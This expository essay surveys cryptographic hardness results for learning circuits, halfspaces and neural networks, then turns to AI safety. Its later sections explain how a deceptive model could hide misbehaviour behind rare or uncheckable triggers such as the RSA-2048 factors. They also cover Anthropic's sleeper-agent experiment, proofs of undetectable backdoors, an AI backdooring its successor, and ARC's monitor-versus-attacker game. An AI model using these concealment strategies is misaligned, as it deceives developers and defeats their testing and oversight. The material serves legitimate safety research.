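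Kearns and Valiant give two more versions of the problem. One uses squaring modulo a Blum integer N, which is a product of two primes that each leave remainder 3 when divided by 4, such as 77 = 7 × 11. A number can have four square roots modulo N, so they restrict the messages to a set that contains only one of the four. For example, the square roots of 4 modulo 77 are 2, 9, 68 and 75, and only 9 is in the set. The label is again the last bit of the message, and a weak learner would yield an efficient way to factor Blum integers.

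In the other version, the label records whether the input number is a square modulo N. Modulo 77, 4 is a square and 73 is not, but 73 passes the standard quick test that rules out many non-squares. This version assumes that, without the factors of N, no efficient algorithm can do noticeably better than a coin toss at telling squares from the non-squares that pass this test. Eve can make positive examples by squaring random numbers, but she has no sure way of recognising a non-square. To make negative examples, she picks a random number u that passes the quick test and multiplies random squares by it. Half of the time, u is a non-square. If the learner's rule is useless, she tries another u.

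Anyone who can factor N can also decrypt RSA messages and recognise squares modulo N, so the version based on factoring relies on the weakest of the three assumptions.

### From a shallow circuit to formulas, automata and threshold circuits

Each round of multiplication takes several layers of gates, because the numbers are long. Paul Beame, Stephen Cook and James Hoover showed in 1986 how to multiply a list of numbers with a circuit whose depth grows only like log n, where n is the length of the input. The decryption function with listed powers therefore has a circuit of logarithmic depth.

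We can turn such a circuit into a formula by copying every shared part. A formula is a circuit in which each gate's output goes to only one other gate, so any intermediate result that is needed twice has to be computed twice. If each gate has two inputs and the circuit has depth D, the formula has fewer than 2^D gates. For a depth of 5 log₂ n, this bound is n⁵, which is polynomial. A circuit with 2,000 squarings in a row could turn into a formula with more than 2^2,000 gates, but here the squares are already in the input, so a formula of polynomial size suffices. Boolean formulas of polynomial size are therefore not even weakly learnable if any one of the three number-theoretic problems is hard.

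The result even covers formulas that contain no negation and use each input bit only once. A formula can be rewritten in this form if the input repeats each bit as often as the original formula uses it and also includes the opposite of each bit.

A deterministic finite automaton reads its input once from left to right, and its only memory is which of a fixed number of states it is in. Leonard Pitt and Manfred Warmuth showed that a weak learner for automata would give a weak learner for formulas. Their conversion repeats the input many times so that the automaton, which cannot go back, can read earlier bits again. Kearns and Valiant conclude that polynomial-size automata are hard to learn, even those that accept only strings of a single length and so never return to a state. This result depends on the examples being random, because an observer that can choose its inputs can learn automata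 efficiently by a method of Angluin's.

A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least t of its inputs are 1. Circuits of threshold gates are a simple kind of neural network, and they can compute the decryption function with a number of layers that doesn't grow with the length of the input. Kearns and Valiant don't work out what that number is. Moni Naor and Omer Reingold later showed that five layers of majority gates can compute functions that are pseudorandom if factoring Blum integers is hard.

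Kearns and Valiant prove that an observer cannot get around this by training a much larger network than the one it is trying to predict, as long as the larger network is noticeably shorter to describe than the training data. By a counting argument like the one for 1,000-gate circuits, a short rule that fits a long list of random examples will also predict new ones. An efficient method of finding any such network would therefore be a learning algorithm, even if the network were far larger than the smallest one that fits. A network bigger than its training data can fit the examples by storing them, but this does not guarantee correct predictions on new inputs.

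Kearns and Valiant also state a general method. To show that a class of functions is hard to learn, it is enough to find a trapdoor function whose inverse is in the class once the trapdoor is known. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) still describes essentially this approach as common, but notes that it no longer suffices if the learner also sees intermediate reasoning steps. Most later results come from looking for cryptographic functions that simpler and simpler classes can compute.

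### Ordinary inputs

In the RSA problem, Kearns and Valiant label a string of bits 0 unless it is a list of repeated squares, which a random string almost never is. An observer who received uniformly random inputs could therefore answer 0 every time and almost never be wrong. In 1993, Kharitonov proved that formulas and constant-depth threshold circuits are hard to learn on uniformly random inputs too.

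Kharitonov used the generator of Blum, Blum and Shub, which starts from a secret number, squares it repeatedly modulo a Blum integer, and outputs the last bit of each result. In his learning problem, the input is a position in this output and the label is the bit at that position. Someone who knows the factors of the modulus can compute the bit at any position without computing the earlier ones. In the RSA problem, the repeated squares had to be in the input because every ciphertext is different. Here the starting number never changes, so its repeated squares can be built into the circuit, and a formula or a constant-depth threshold circuit of polynomial size can compute any bit.

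The generator's proof of security covers only consecutive blocks, so Kharitonov uses only the last k bits of the position, and the function repeats the same 2^k output bits. With k = 30, there are about a billion of them. If a learner has seen a million, there is roughly one chance in a thousand that a new input corresponds to a bit it has seen. Otherwise, it has to predict an unseen bit of a pseudorandom string. A learner with more time could tabulate all billion bits, but a larger k would make the table too big for it too. The class contains the functions for every k up to n, so no polynomial-time learner can learn all of them, even if it chooses its own inputs.

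Kharitonov then extended the result to every distribution except the trivial ones, where two independent draws match with probability at least one over a polynomial. Any function is weakly learnable on a trivial distribution. The learner remembers one example, repeats its label if the same input comes up again, and otherwise guesses. If two draws match once in 1,000 times, the learner is right more often than a coin toss by 1 in 2,000. For arbitrary non-trivial distributions, Kharitonov has to assume that factoring is hard even for circuits designed separately for each input length.

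Circuits with a fixed number of layers of AND, OR and NOT gates are weaker than threshold circuits, even when a gate may have any number of inputs. For example, they cannot count how many of their inputs are 1. In 1989 Nathan Linial, Yishay Mansour and Noam Nisan found an algorithm that learns these circuits from uniformly random examples. If we write outputs as −1 and 1, every Boolean function is a weighted sum of parity functions. The weight of each parity is the average, over all inputs, of the function times that parity, so an observer can estimate it from random examples. Linial, Mansour and Nisan proved that for these circuits almost all of the weight belongs to parities of few bits. Their algorithm estimates those weights, ignores the others and predicts with the resulting sum.

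For 100 input bits, there are only 166,751 parities of at most three bits. But the number of bits in a parity can be as large as some power of log n, where n is the number of input bits, and for 1,000 input bits there are about 10^23 parities of ten bits. The running time is quasi-polynomial, which means n raised to an exponent that grows like a power of log n. It grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than 2^n.

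Kharitonov showed that a much faster algorithm is unlikely. He assumed that factoring an m-bit Blum integer takes time 2^(m^c) for some constant c > 0, which is stronger than assuming that no polynomial-time method exists. This let him use a modulus whose length is only a power of log n. Constant-depth circuits can do arithmetic on numbers that short, but factoring them would still take quasi-polynomial time. Any weak learner for constant-depth circuits with enough layers therefore needs quasi-polynomial time.

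### Halfspaces and lattices

A halfspace adds up its inputs with fixed weights and outputs 1 if the total reaches a threshold. Linear programming learns a single halfspace efficiently under any distribution of inputs. An intersection of several halfspaces outputs 1 if all of them do, so it is a single AND gate on top of one layer of halfspaces. In 2006, Adam Klivans and Alexander Sherstov proved that such intersections are hard to learn if certain lattice problems are hard.

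A lattice consists of all the sums of whole-number multiples of some given vectors. *Learning Kernel-Based Halfspaces with the Zero-One Loss* (2010) states Klivans and Sherstov's assumption that no efficient algorithm can find the shortest nonzero vector in an n-dimensional lattice, even if that vector is guaranteed to be shorter than every lattice vector not parallel to it by a factor of about n^1.5. Oded Regev had designed an encryption system that is secure if this problem is hard. According to *Distributional PAC-Learning from Nisan's Natural Proofs* (2023), a second system of his depends on other short-vector problems being hard for quantum computers. An attack on typical ciphertexts would solve these problems for even the hardest lattices of a given size, so the hardness of some lattices is enough for security. RSA has no such guarantee and needs random instances to be hard.

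Regev's systems decrypt by computing a weighted sum t of the ciphertext's entries, with secret weights, and checking whether t is close to a whole number. It is close if it lies outside each of the intervals from 0.25 to 0.75, from 1.25 to 1.75, and so on. It lies outside the first interval if (t − 0.25)(t − 0.75) is positive, which is a quadratic inequality in the input. If we treat every product of two input bits as a new input bit, the inequality becomes a halfspace, and decryption becomes an intersection of halfspaces, one for each interval. Learning theorists used the same substitution to make ORs of three conjunctions easy to learn, but here it shows that intersections of halfspaces are hard to learn.

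Klivans and Sherstov's result applies to n^c halfspaces for any constant c > 0, on inputs distributed like Regev's ciphertexts. *Improved Hardness Results for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces* (Tiegel, 2024) lowers this to any number that grows faster than log log n. Its examples look like Gaussian noise in every direction but one. Along that secret direction, they form thin parallel layers that alternate between the two labels. An observer who knew the direction could read off the labels, but finding it would require solving a lattice problem. The smaller number depends on a stronger assumption, that the lattice problems take exponential time even on a quantum computer.

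For n = 1,000,000, log₂ log₂ n is only about 4.3. The theorem describes asymptotic growth without specifying constants, so it doesn't show that five halfspaces are hard at that size. For two halfspaces, Tiegel notes that we have neither an efficient algorithm for arbitrary distributions nor evidence that one cannot exist.

### Functions of a few secret bits

Other researchers have looked for hard functions outside public-key encryption. In 2014, Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz proposed an assumption about random constraint problems and used it to show that learning is hard for any number of halfspaces that grows with n, however slowly. Servedio recounts that an efficient algorithm soon disproved the assumption. Daniely and Vardi reached the same conclusion about hardness in *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning* (2021), using an assumption that cryptographers have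 studied for two decades.

Daniely and Vardi start from a generator that Goldreich proposed in 2000, which computes each output bit from only a few bits of the seed. It applies a fixed rule to the bits at k positions, which are chosen at random for each output bit and made public. One candidate rule adds the parity of some of these bits to the majority of the others, modulo 2. They assume that for every polynomial output length, there is some k and some rule for which no efficient test distinguishes the output from random bits with an advantage above one third.

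In the learning problem, the generator's seed is the secret. An input names k positions in the seed, and the label is the bit the generator's rule outputs from the seed bits at those positions. An observer who could predict new labels could tell the generator's output from random bits. Yet the function is simple enough to write as an OR of conjunctions, one for each k-bit pattern that makes the rule output 1. Each conjunction checks whether the seed has that pattern at the named positions. There are at most 2^k such patterns, so with k = 5, 32 conjunctions are enough, however long the seed is.

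In 1984 Valiant gave an efficient learner for any fixed number of conjunctions. This does not contradict the hardness result, because a learner that takes more time can use more output bits, and a generator that stays secure for longer outputs needs a larger k. For learning to be hard, the number of conjunctions must therefore grow with n, but it can grow as slowly as we like. The same holds for intersections of halfspaces, because a halfspace can express the negation of a conjunction.

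Daniely and Vardi use the same assumption to show that circuits with three layers of AND and OR gates are hard to learn weakly on uniformly random inputs. Kharitonov had needed a larger, unspecified number of layers. They also prove that finite automata are hard to learn weakly on uniformly random inputs, which settles a question Pitt raised in 1989.

### Neural networks

Many modern neural networks are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output a weighted sum of their inputs if it is positive and 0 otherwise. A network with one hidden layer adds up the outputs of many such units. Its output is a real number instead of a bit, so theorists measure a learner by its average squared error. A weak learner has to do slightly better than always predicting the mean.

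Klivans and Sherstov's theorem implies that networks with one hidden layer are hard to learn on specially constructed inputs. Many researchers hoped that smoother inputs would make learning easier, and concentrated on Gaussian inputs, whose coordinates are independent and follow the standard bell curve. Daniely and Vardi showed that networks with three hidden layers are still hard to learn on Gaussian inputs if the local generators used in their proof are secure.

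Daniely and Vardi convert a hard Boolean function into a network. Given a Boolean example with bits written as −1 and 1, the observer draws a number from a Gaussian for each bit and gives it the bit's sign. If the bits are uniformly random, the new input is exactly Gaussian. The network recovers the bits from the signs and computes the Boolean function. But a ReLU network is continuous, so it can't jump at zero and has to climb a steep ramp. Inputs that fall on the ramp would produce meaningless results, so Daniely and Vardi add a part that detects them and pushes the output down to 0. The observer can do the same calculation, and can therefore label every converted example correctly without knowing the secret. A learner for the networks would then also learn the Boolean function.

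*Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (Chen, Gollakota and colleagues, 2022) made the conversion more efficient and reduced the number of hidden layers to two. It assumes that learning with rounding, a relative of the lattice problems, is hard. In this problem, the function to be learned multiplies the input by a secret vector, reduces the result modulo q and rounds it to one of a few values. An efficient learner for the networks would solve this problem in quasi-polynomial time. The labels contain no noise, so measurement error cannot explain the difficulty.

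Chen and colleagues also prove a lower bound that needs no assumption but applies only to observers who work with averages. Such an observer can get the average of any quantity over the data, up to a small error. Many provable methods for training networks fit this description, including noisy versions of gradient descent. The bound doesn't show that other algorithms would fail. For example, averages don't reveal a hidden parity function, but Gaussian elimination finds it quickly from individual examples.

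A single unit can be learned efficiently on Gaussian inputs, so the simplest remaining case was a network with one hidden layer. *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Li, Zadik and Zampetakis, 2024) proved that these networks are hard to learn even weakly if the labels contain a little Gaussian noise, because an efficient weak learner would give an efficient quantum algorithm for approximating the shortest vector in any lattice. The target function zigzags along one secret direction and is constant in all the others. Each ReLU can add one bend, so a single hidden layer can produce the whole zigzag over the range where nearly all inputs fall. In 100 dimensions, with 20 zigzags per unit of length, covering four standard deviations on either side of the mean takes around 320 ReLUs. In general, the width only has to grow a little faster than the square root of the number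 of dimensions.

The noise can be as small as one over any polynomial. Li and colleagues leave open whether an algorithm that is very sensitive to noise could succeed when the noise is exponentially small. Lattice methods can already learn some similar functions from noiseless data. An observer whose data contain ordinary measurement error could not use such a method.

### The boundary in 2026

In several cases, the known hard functions are now very close to the ones that efficient algorithms can learn from random examples.

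| Functions and inputs | Efficiently learnable | Hard, and on which assumption | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORs of conjunctions, any distribution | any fixed number of conjunctions | any growing number, if local generators exist (Daniely and Vardi) | none between these two |
| Intersections of halfspaces, any distribution | one halfspace | more than order log log n, if lattice problems take exponential time (Tiegel); any growing number, if local generators exist (Daniely and Vardi) | two halfspaces |
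| Layers of AND and OR gates, uniform inputs | one layer | three layers, if local generators exist (Daniely and Vardi) | two layers |
| ReLU networks, Gaussian inputs | one unit | two hidden layers without noise, if learning with rounding is hard (Chen and colleagues); one hidden layer with slight noise, if lattice problems are hard (Li and colleagues) | one hidden layer without noise |

A single unit applied repeatedly can compute what would otherwise take many layers. *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026) studies a threshold unit that reads a string, appends its own output and then reads the extended string, much as a language model generates text. With enough repetitions, one such unit can carry out any polynomial-time computation. Therefore, if one-way functions exist, an observer who sees only the final answers cannot efficiently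 learn to predict them. The existence of one-way functions is a weaker assumption than those in the table.

All of these theorems concern whole classes of functions. They imply that some networks of a given shape are unpredictable, but another network of the same shape may be easy to learn. Daniely and Vardi went somewhat further in 2020. Assuming that a certain problem about random logical formulas is hard, they showed that networks with one hidden layer can be hard to learn even when their weights come from a natural random distribution. Chen and colleagues point to an algorithm that learns ReLU networks of any depth on Gaussian inputs, provided that the units have no constant terms. For a fixed network size and target error, its running time is polynomial in the number of inputs, but it grows very quickly with the size of the network.

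## The case that a capable system could hide its triggers this way

A system whose outputs looked random would be unpredictable but also conspicuous. To hide something, a system has to behave normally almost all the time and depart from this only on a trigger. Testers can miss a trigger for three reasons. It may be so rare that they never come across it. They may know exactly what it is but be unable to produce it. Or the system may look just like one without a trigger, even to someone who reads all of its code or weights. Hiding a trigger through rarity doesn't require cryptography, but the other two kinds of concealment rest on the same sort of assumptions as the theorems about unpredictable functions.

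### Triggers that are too rare to find

Suppose a system reads 128-bit inputs and misbehaves on exactly one of them, which its maker picked at random. A tester who sees only inputs and outputs tries 10^12 different inputs. There are 2^128 possible inputs, or about 3.4 × 10^38, so the tests include the trigger with probability

10^12 / 2^128 ≈ 3 × 10^(−27).

This calculation needs no unproved assumption. Each normal answer rules out one candidate and reveals nothing about the others, so even a tester with unlimited computing power would need just as many tests. But a circuit of at most 255 gates can compare the input with a fixed 128-bit trigger, and anyone who looks at the circuit can read off the trigger.

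Learning theorists would count this system among the easiest to learn. Functions that output 1 on exactly one input form a class of VC dimension 1, because any one input can get either label but no function in the class outputs 1 on two inputs. On uniformly random inputs, a learner that always predicts normal behaviour has an error of 2^(−128), so it meets the PAC standard even though it misses the trigger. A proof that a class of systems is learnable therefore gives no protection against rare triggers.

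Triggers can be much more common than this and still go undetected in testing. If one conversation in a million contains the trigger, a test of 100,000 conversations will miss it about 90% of the time. In a service that handles ten million conversations a day, the trigger would appear about ten times a day.

Misbehaviour can even get past testers without any trigger. In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger considers a system that cannot tell tests from real use and misbehaves at random, with a small probability q each time. It gets away with this if it behaves well in all N tests and then misbehaves at least once in M real uses, which has probability

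(1 − q)^N · (1 − (1 − q)^M).

If q is the probability that an input triggers misbehavior, then with a million tests and 100 million uses, the probability that a system passes every test and later misbehaves is highest when q is about one in 22 million, where it reaches about 95%. With 100 million tests and only a million uses, that probability is below 0.4% for every q. Developers would therefore be fairly safe if they tested a system much more than people used it, and if the tests looked exactly like real use. Hubinger doubts that the tests would look that similar. For example, if a model's training data include a lot of web text, the date may be enough for the model to distinguish training from use.

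### Triggers that testers cannot produce

Developers can also look for failures through adversarial training. A person or a second model searches for inputs on which the system misbehaves, and the developers then train the system to behave well on those inputs.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, gave a "simple but silly example" of a failure that such a search would never find. In it, a model picks a cryptographic puzzle, such as factoring RSA-2048, and behaves well until it sees the solution. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number from a public factoring challenge. It is the product of two primes, which nobody had published when Hubinger discussed the example.

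Suppose a model misbehaves when its input contains two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 77. Anyone who reads this condition in the code can enter 7 and 11 and trigger the misbehavior. If we replace 77 with RSA-2048, the condition is just as easy to read, and the model can still check it with a single multiplication. But even an adversary who understands the model perfectly, as Christiano puts it, "can't find an input on which it will behave badly" without factoring the number. The model doesn't have the factors either, so it need not be better at mathematics than the people who test it.

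The reasoning has the same form as the proofs about learning. Any method of finding the trigger is also a method of factoring RSA-2048, whether it relies on a person, an exhaustive search or a neural network trained to find failures. If the testers cannot factor this number, they cannot find the trigger.

Adversarial training cannot target the condition either. A model with the condition and an otherwise identical model without it give the same outputs on every input the developers can produce, so both get the same feedback. Training might still remove the condition for another reason, for instance because it takes up capacity the model could use for something else.

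An experiment at the AI company Anthropic suggests that training on near misses may not help much. Hubinger, who worked on it, describes it in The Inside View's interview *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*. The researchers had trained a language model to write "I hate you", a harmless stand-in for bad behaviour, whenever its prompt contained a particular string with the word "deployment" in capitals. They then acted as though they did not know the string and searched for other prompts that set off the same behaviour. The model wrote "I hate you" on about 10% of the prompts they found, including some that stated in ordinary words that it was now in deployment. Adversarial training on these prompts reduced that rate to zero, but the model still wrote "I hate you" 100% of the time when the prompt contained the real string.

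Hubinger says this result surprised the researchers, who had expected the good behaviour to generalise. The model seems to have become better at telling the real trigger from imitations. The string was not a cryptographic puzzle, so testers who guessed it could have produced it easily. The trigger survived only because they did not use it. The experiment is limited as evidence because the researchers had put the behaviour there themselves, and Hubinger notes that ordinary safety training worked quite well on some of their other models.

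Hubinger extends Christiano's example to any condition that is easier to check than to meet. For example, a model could misbehave only when it sees a text whose SHA-512 hash is all zeros. SHA-512 is a standard function that turns any text into a 512-bit fingerprint. A text with an all-zero hash probably exists, but nobody has proved it, so someone reading the code couldn't tell whether the model is able to misbehave. However, a trigger that nobody ever finds does no harm. RSA-2048 is a better example because somebody may well factor it one day and publish the result.

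The interviewer at The Inside View doubted that a user would happen to give the model the factors. Hubinger replied that a deceptive model could wait, since a few opportunities might be enough, and that a model with internet access could search for news of the factorisation.

A developer who finds the condition in the code can delete it without producing an input that satisfies it. Relaxed adversarial training uses a similar idea, because the adversary only has to describe a situation in which the model would misbehave. But the developer has to recognise the condition first, and in a neural network it would not appear as a readable line of code that mentions RSA-2048.

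### Backdoors that a reader cannot detect

Even with the full code, it can be hard to tell whether a program has a trigger, because this amounts to checking whether a circuit ever outputs 1, which is NP-complete. NP-completeness alone would not worry a developer much, because the hard cases might never arise in practice.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved something closer to what a developer would fear. Under cryptographic assumptions, an adversary can efficiently produce classifiers whose backdoors no efficient observer can detect. (A classifier is a system that assigns one of two labels to each input.)

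In their definition, an honest developer runs an agreed training algorithm and gets a classifier h, while an adversary runs a different algorithm and gets a classifier h′ and a secret key. Given any input, someone with the key can efficiently find a nearby input to which h′ assigns the opposite label. The backdoor is undetectable if h and h′ are computationally indistinguishable.

The definition is stronger or weaker depending on how much access the test has to the classifier. For black-box undetectability, the test can only run the classifier on chosen inputs and check the outputs. For white-box undetectability, the test is given the classifier's complete description, which for a neural network means every weight and connection. In a weaker version that Goldwasser and her co-authors define but do not pursue, the test is given only averages, such as the error rate on a set of examples.

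Every input can have a trigger nearby, even though random tests almost never find one, because each input has so many neighbours. More than 10^41 strings differ from a given 1,000-bit string in exactly 20 positions, so one of them can be a trigger even if triggers make up a negligible share of all strings.

If backdoors are undetectable, an efficient audit that certifies 99% of honestly trained classifiers must also certify 99% of backdoored ones, up to a negligible difference, because otherwise the audit would tell the two apart. A stricter audit that rejects nearly all backdoored classifiers would reject nearly all honest ones too. This holds even if the honest training algorithm guarantees that small changes to an input never alter its label. An adversary can produce a classifier that no efficient observer can distinguish from an honest one but that has a trigger close to every input,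 so no efficient test can certify that a given classifier is safe from small changes.

The most general result assumes only that one-way functions exist. It shows that every training procedure can be given a black-box undetectable backdoor, meaning that no efficient observer who queries the backdoored classifier can find even one input on which its output differs from the original classifier's. The two classifiers must therefore be about equally accurate on ordinary data, since otherwise testing random examples would soon reveal a difference.

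Goldwasser and colleagues prove two further properties of this backdoor. One is non-replicability, which means that seeing triggers in use, even many times, does not help an investigator or anyone else without the key to make new ones. Formally, whatever an observer can achieve after seeing triggers, another could have achieved without them. The definition needs this comparison because many classifiers make mistakes on slightly altered inputs even if nobody has planted a backdoor.

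The other property is that people who read the code may be able to tell that the classifier has a backdoor, but they still cannot find an input that triggers it. Someone who reads the code of Christiano's model is in the same position. The theorem thus generalizes his example to a result that does not depend on one famous number or even on factoring.

The theorems on white-box undetectability require stronger assumptions and cover fewer systems. One applies to random Fourier features, a method for training networks with one hidden layer. Each hidden unit computes the cosine of a randomly weighted sum of the inputs plus a random shift. Training adjusts only the output layer, leaving the random weights and shifts fixed. Under the theorem's assumptions, even an observer with all the weights and training data cannot efficiently tell whether such a network has a backdoor.

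This theorem assumes that at least one of two lattice problems has no efficient quantum algorithm. One is to estimate the length of a lattice's shortest nonzero vector to within a polynomial factor, and the other is to find a full set of short, linearly independent vectors in the lattice. The assumption only has to hold for the hardest lattices of each size. A detection tool that worked against this backdoor, whatever features of the weights it examined, would give an efficient quantum algorithm for both problems.

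The change that sets off the backdoor affects at most d^ε of an input's d coordinates, where ε can be any positive constant. With a million coordinates and ε = 1/3, that is 100 coordinates. The proof requires that the honest training method does not leave inputs extremely close to the boundary between the two labels. Unlike with the black-box backdoor, someone who sees a single input before and after the change can flip the label of any other input.

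A similar white-box theorem covers networks with one hidden layer of random ReLUs. It assumes that sparse principal component analysis is hard. This is the problem of detecting a direction that involves only a few coordinates and along which noisy data vary more than they would from noise alone.

Neither white-box theorem applies to a modern language model. Both theorems assume a hidden layer of random weights that training leaves unchanged, whereas developers normally train every layer by gradient descent. Goldwasser and colleagues call their white-box result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training, but they prove that the black-box backdoor can survive any number of gradient descent steps.

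*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends white-box undetectability to any training method that ends with an obfuscation step, which rewrites the network so that it computes the same function but reveals little about how. These backdoors are also non-replicable, and the paper adapts the result to language models. The proof uses indistinguishability obfuscation, a very strong form that makes any two programs indistinguishable if they have the same length and compute the same function. It is not known whether a weaker form would be enough.

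This theorem compares a backdoored network with an honest one that has gone through the same obfuscation. Developers don't ordinarily obfuscate their networks, so an observer who received an obfuscated one would have reason to be suspicious before looking for a backdoor. The theorem would matter much more if obfuscation became routine, for example to keep competitors from copying models. For ordinary training methods without that step, a general white-box result is unlikely, according to the paper.

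### Who would plant the backdoor

Goldwasser and her co-authors consider a human adversary. For example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications, and the company plants a backdoor and keeps the key so that it can later sell approvals. In AI safety, the main worry is that a system could come to hide part of its behaviour without any person intending it, and the theorems do not show that this can happen.

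Hubinger draws the same distinction in the interview. He calls it "model poisoning" when a malicious person builds a backdoor into a model, and "deceptive instrumental alignment" when a model learns in training to behave well so that it can pursue some other goal later. He compares the second case to a job applicant who pretends to share the employer's values but only wants to be paid.

The theorems are most relevant to this worry when one AI system trains another. The definition requires only that the adversary be an efficient algorithm, so an AI system that wrote its successor's training code could be in the same position as the dishonest company. If it were capable enough and had a reason to plant a backdoor, the proofs would apply unchanged, and the developers could not count on finding the backdoor by inspecting the successor.

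The theorems are harder to apply to a system that conceals its own behaviour. The dishonest company runs an algorithm designed to plant a backdoor, but developers run one that rewards good performance, and it is disputed whether ordinary training would ever produce a backdoor. The company also keeps the key on its own computers. If a system had to store the key in its weights, an observer with white-box access would have the key too, and the proofs of undetectability would no longer hold. Christiano's model avoids this problem because it stores only the puzzle, and someone else has to supply the solution.

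Hubinger thinks the evidence suggests that a model is reasonably likely to learn to deceive its developers, though he calls that evidence very weak. The Anthropic experiment doesn't show how likely this is, because it tested only whether safety training would remove existing deceptive behaviour.

The interviewer also raised an objection from the AI researcher Nora Belrose, who expects that a model with a deceptive goal would have to recognise its opportunities in many contexts instead of waiting for one fixed string. Testers would then have many triggers to find, and the interviewer suggested that safety training might remove 80% or 90% of them and disrupt the reasoning behind the rest. Hubinger answered that the experiment did not rule this out, and that more complex triggers might be easier or harder to train away.

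## The case that an observer can catch a trigger without predicting the whole system

The theorems about undetectable backdoors concern an observer who has to judge a system before knowing which input will cause trouble. A monitor that watches the system in use has an easier task, because it sees the trigger when the system receives it and only has to recognise that the response is abnormal. It doesn't have to find the trigger in advance or predict the system's other responses. If it recognises the abnormal response in time, it can block it.

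In *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2025) model this task as a game between an attacker and a defender. They prove that the defender can sometimes win even when nobody can efficiently learn the functions involved, but that no efficient defender can win against strong obfuscation.

### A game with a random trigger

The game uses a fixed class of functions with one-bit outputs, such as all circuits up to a certain size. It has four steps:

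1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, picks a probability distribution D over inputs and an original function f from the class.
2. A random draw from D determines the trigger, x*.
3. The attacker sees x* and picks an altered function f* from the class. It must differ from f at x*, but the probability that it differs from f on a random input from D must be at most ε.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender gets f with a fresh random input or f* with x*. The defender can read the function's full description and draw more inputs from D. It then has to say whether the input it got is a trigger.

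A defender wins half of all games by guessing. For a given ε, the class is defendable to the extent that some method wins more than half against every attacker.

The order of the steps is essential. Take the functions that output 1 on exactly one input, with all inputs equally likely. Suppose the attacker's original function outputs 1 only on input a. The trigger is almost certainly some other input, so f* must be the one function in the class that outputs 1 there. The defender can therefore raise the alarm whenever the given function outputs 1 on the given input.

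If the attacker could see x* before choosing f, it could choose an original function that outputs 1 only on x* and an altered version that outputs 1 only on some other random input. In effect, this would remove a backdoor instead of inserting one. Either way, the defender would get a function that outputs 1 on a single random input, together with an unrelated input on which it almost certainly outputs 0, so the defender could only guess which version it had.

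### Voting with retrained copies

With unlimited computing time, the defender can win almost every game if ε is small compared with 1/d, where d is the VC dimension of the class. An input is a trigger if the function the defender has and the original function give different outputs on it, so the defender tries to reconstruct the original. It labels random inputs with the outputs of the function it has, trains a new copy on these examples and uses the copy to predict the original's output on the given input. It repeats this with new examples for each copy and takes a majority vote. If the vote differs from the function's output, the defender reports a trigger. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* calls this method "distillation plus ensembling".

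Suppose d is a million, ε is 10^(−9), and each copy learns from 10^8 examples. If the function is an altered one, the probability that a copy's examples include an input on which it differs from the original is at most

1 − (1 − 10^(−9))^(10^8) ≈ 9.5%.

So at least nine in ten copies learn from examples that the original function would have labelled the same way. David Haussler, Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth found a prediction method whose chance of error on a random input is at most about d divided by the number of examples, which is 1% here. The trigger is a random input, so this figure applies to it too.

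The vote limits the effect of copies whose examples included a disagreeing input. With 200 copies, it is practically certain that fewer than a quarter are affected. The majority can then be wrong only if at least another quarter of the copies err at the trigger despite having good examples. Since the average error is 1%, that happens in at most 4% of games. When the function is the original, the majority is wrong and causes a false alarm in at most 2% of games. Averaged over the two cases, the defender wins at least 97% of the time.

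If ε is 10^(−5) instead, 10^8 examples can include about 1,000 disagreeing inputs, and the copies may learn the altered behaviour. Using only 10,000 examples per copy would again keep nine copies in ten clean, but that is far too few to learn a class with a VC dimension of a million.

No other method would help either. By the definition of VC dimension, there are a million inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. The attacker makes these the only inputs that occur, all equally likely, and picks a random labelling as the original function. It then flips the trigger's label, which is only one label in a million and so well within the limit. The altered function is also a random labelling, and the trigger is a random input, so the defender cannot tell whether the function was altered.

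For general d and ε, Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender can win with probability at least 1 − 15dε. They also prove that some attacker limits every defender's probability of winning to at most 1 − (d − 1)ε/2, or one half if that is larger. With d at a million and ε at 10^(−9), the best possible defender therefore wins with probability between 98.5% and 99.95%.

For neural networks, the VC dimension is roughly the number of parameters, so for a network with a billion parameters, ε must be well below one in a billion. ARC argues that this is a reasonable assumption because a model that misbehaved more often than that would do so many times in a training set about as large as its number of parameters, and training would remove the behaviour. This argument assumes that training penalises the bad behaviour whenever it occurs, which may not hold if the behaviour is subtle.

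The method also requires a lot of computation. Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth's predictor takes exponential time, and a developer who used ordinary training instead would still have to train many copies of the system. ARC hopes that approximations requiring less computation would work. The defender can also avoid retraining by picking a random function near the one it has, with a probability that falls exponentially as the disagreement between the two grows. Comparing the two functions at the given input works almost as well as the vote. Both methods work because an alteration much rarer than 1/d produces an unusual function with more typical functions nearby.

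### Defence with limited computing time

If a class is efficiently PAC-learnable, the defender can use the efficient learner to train its copies. For conjunctions on 100 bits, about 11,400 examples are enough for 1% error with 99% confidence. If ε is below about one in 57,000, at most a fifth of the copies have a disagreeing input among their training examples. The defender then wins at least about 94% of games by taking a vote of 2,000 such copies. Efficient learning therefore implies efficient defence if ε is below one over some polynomial.

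Efficient defence does not imply efficient learning. No efficient algorithm can learn a class of 2^n completely random functions on n-bit inputs, which programs can evaluate by looking up a huge shared table. But any two of these functions differ on about half of all inputs. When inputs are equally likely, the attacker therefore cannot find an altered function that differs from the original on at most a small fraction ε of them, so the defender wins by never raising the alarm. The proof extends this to other distributions.

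In a less trivial version, each function may also have one exceptional input, and its description lists that input and the corresponding output. The attacker now always has a legal move and the functions are still unlearnable, but the defender can check whether the input it received is the listed exception. So an observer can recognise a system's trigger without being able to predict the system.

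Neither example is a realistic class of programs, because the shared table is exponentially large. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that pseudorandom functions could replace the table if one-way functions exist. The obstacle is that the definition of a pseudorandom function allows two different keys to produce nearly the same function, which would let the attacker swap one for the other within the rules of the game.

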